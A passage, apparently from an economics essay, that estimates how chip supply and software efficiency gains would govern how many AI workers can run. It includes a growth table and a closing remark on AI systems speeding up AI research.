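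Scarcity would also keep such workers expensive, because employers would have to outbid everyone else who wanted the chips. There are already signs of rationing with today's models. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times.

The shortage might not last long, because better software lets existing chips run more workers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimated that better algorithms cut the price of a given AI ability by a factor of three each year. If the computing needed for a job fell equally fast, the number of AI workers would grow much faster than the supply of chips. The table starts with one million workers.

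| Growth of computing capacity | Growth from software | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold a year | Threefold a year | 10 million | 100 million | 1.1 billion |
| 3.4-fold a year | None | 3.4 million | 12 million | 39 million |
| 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | 4.5 million | 20 million | 89 million |
| 1.5-fold a year | None | 1.5 million | 2.2 million | 3.3 million |

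If both trends continue, a system that is scarce when it first appears could be common within three years. It would remain scarce for much longer if software did not improve and capacity grew only as fast as chips improve. The optimistic case requires the largest and most capable models to become cheaper to run as quickly as existing ones have, but Gundlach and his colleagues measured falling prices for abilities that several competing companies could already offer.

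Developers may also use efficiency gains to improve the quality of AI work instead of running more workers, as they have with the leading models. This would matter less for jobs of fixed difficulty. Once an AI system can do bookkeeping, an employer has little reason to pay for a more capable one, so more efficient software would mostly increase the number of AI bookkeepers.

An AI workforce that is tiny compared with the whole economy could still be large for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together have around 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. If 70,000 AI workers could do the same research, they might find ways to run themselves with less computing power and end the shortage sooner, although their experiments would use some of the scarce chips.
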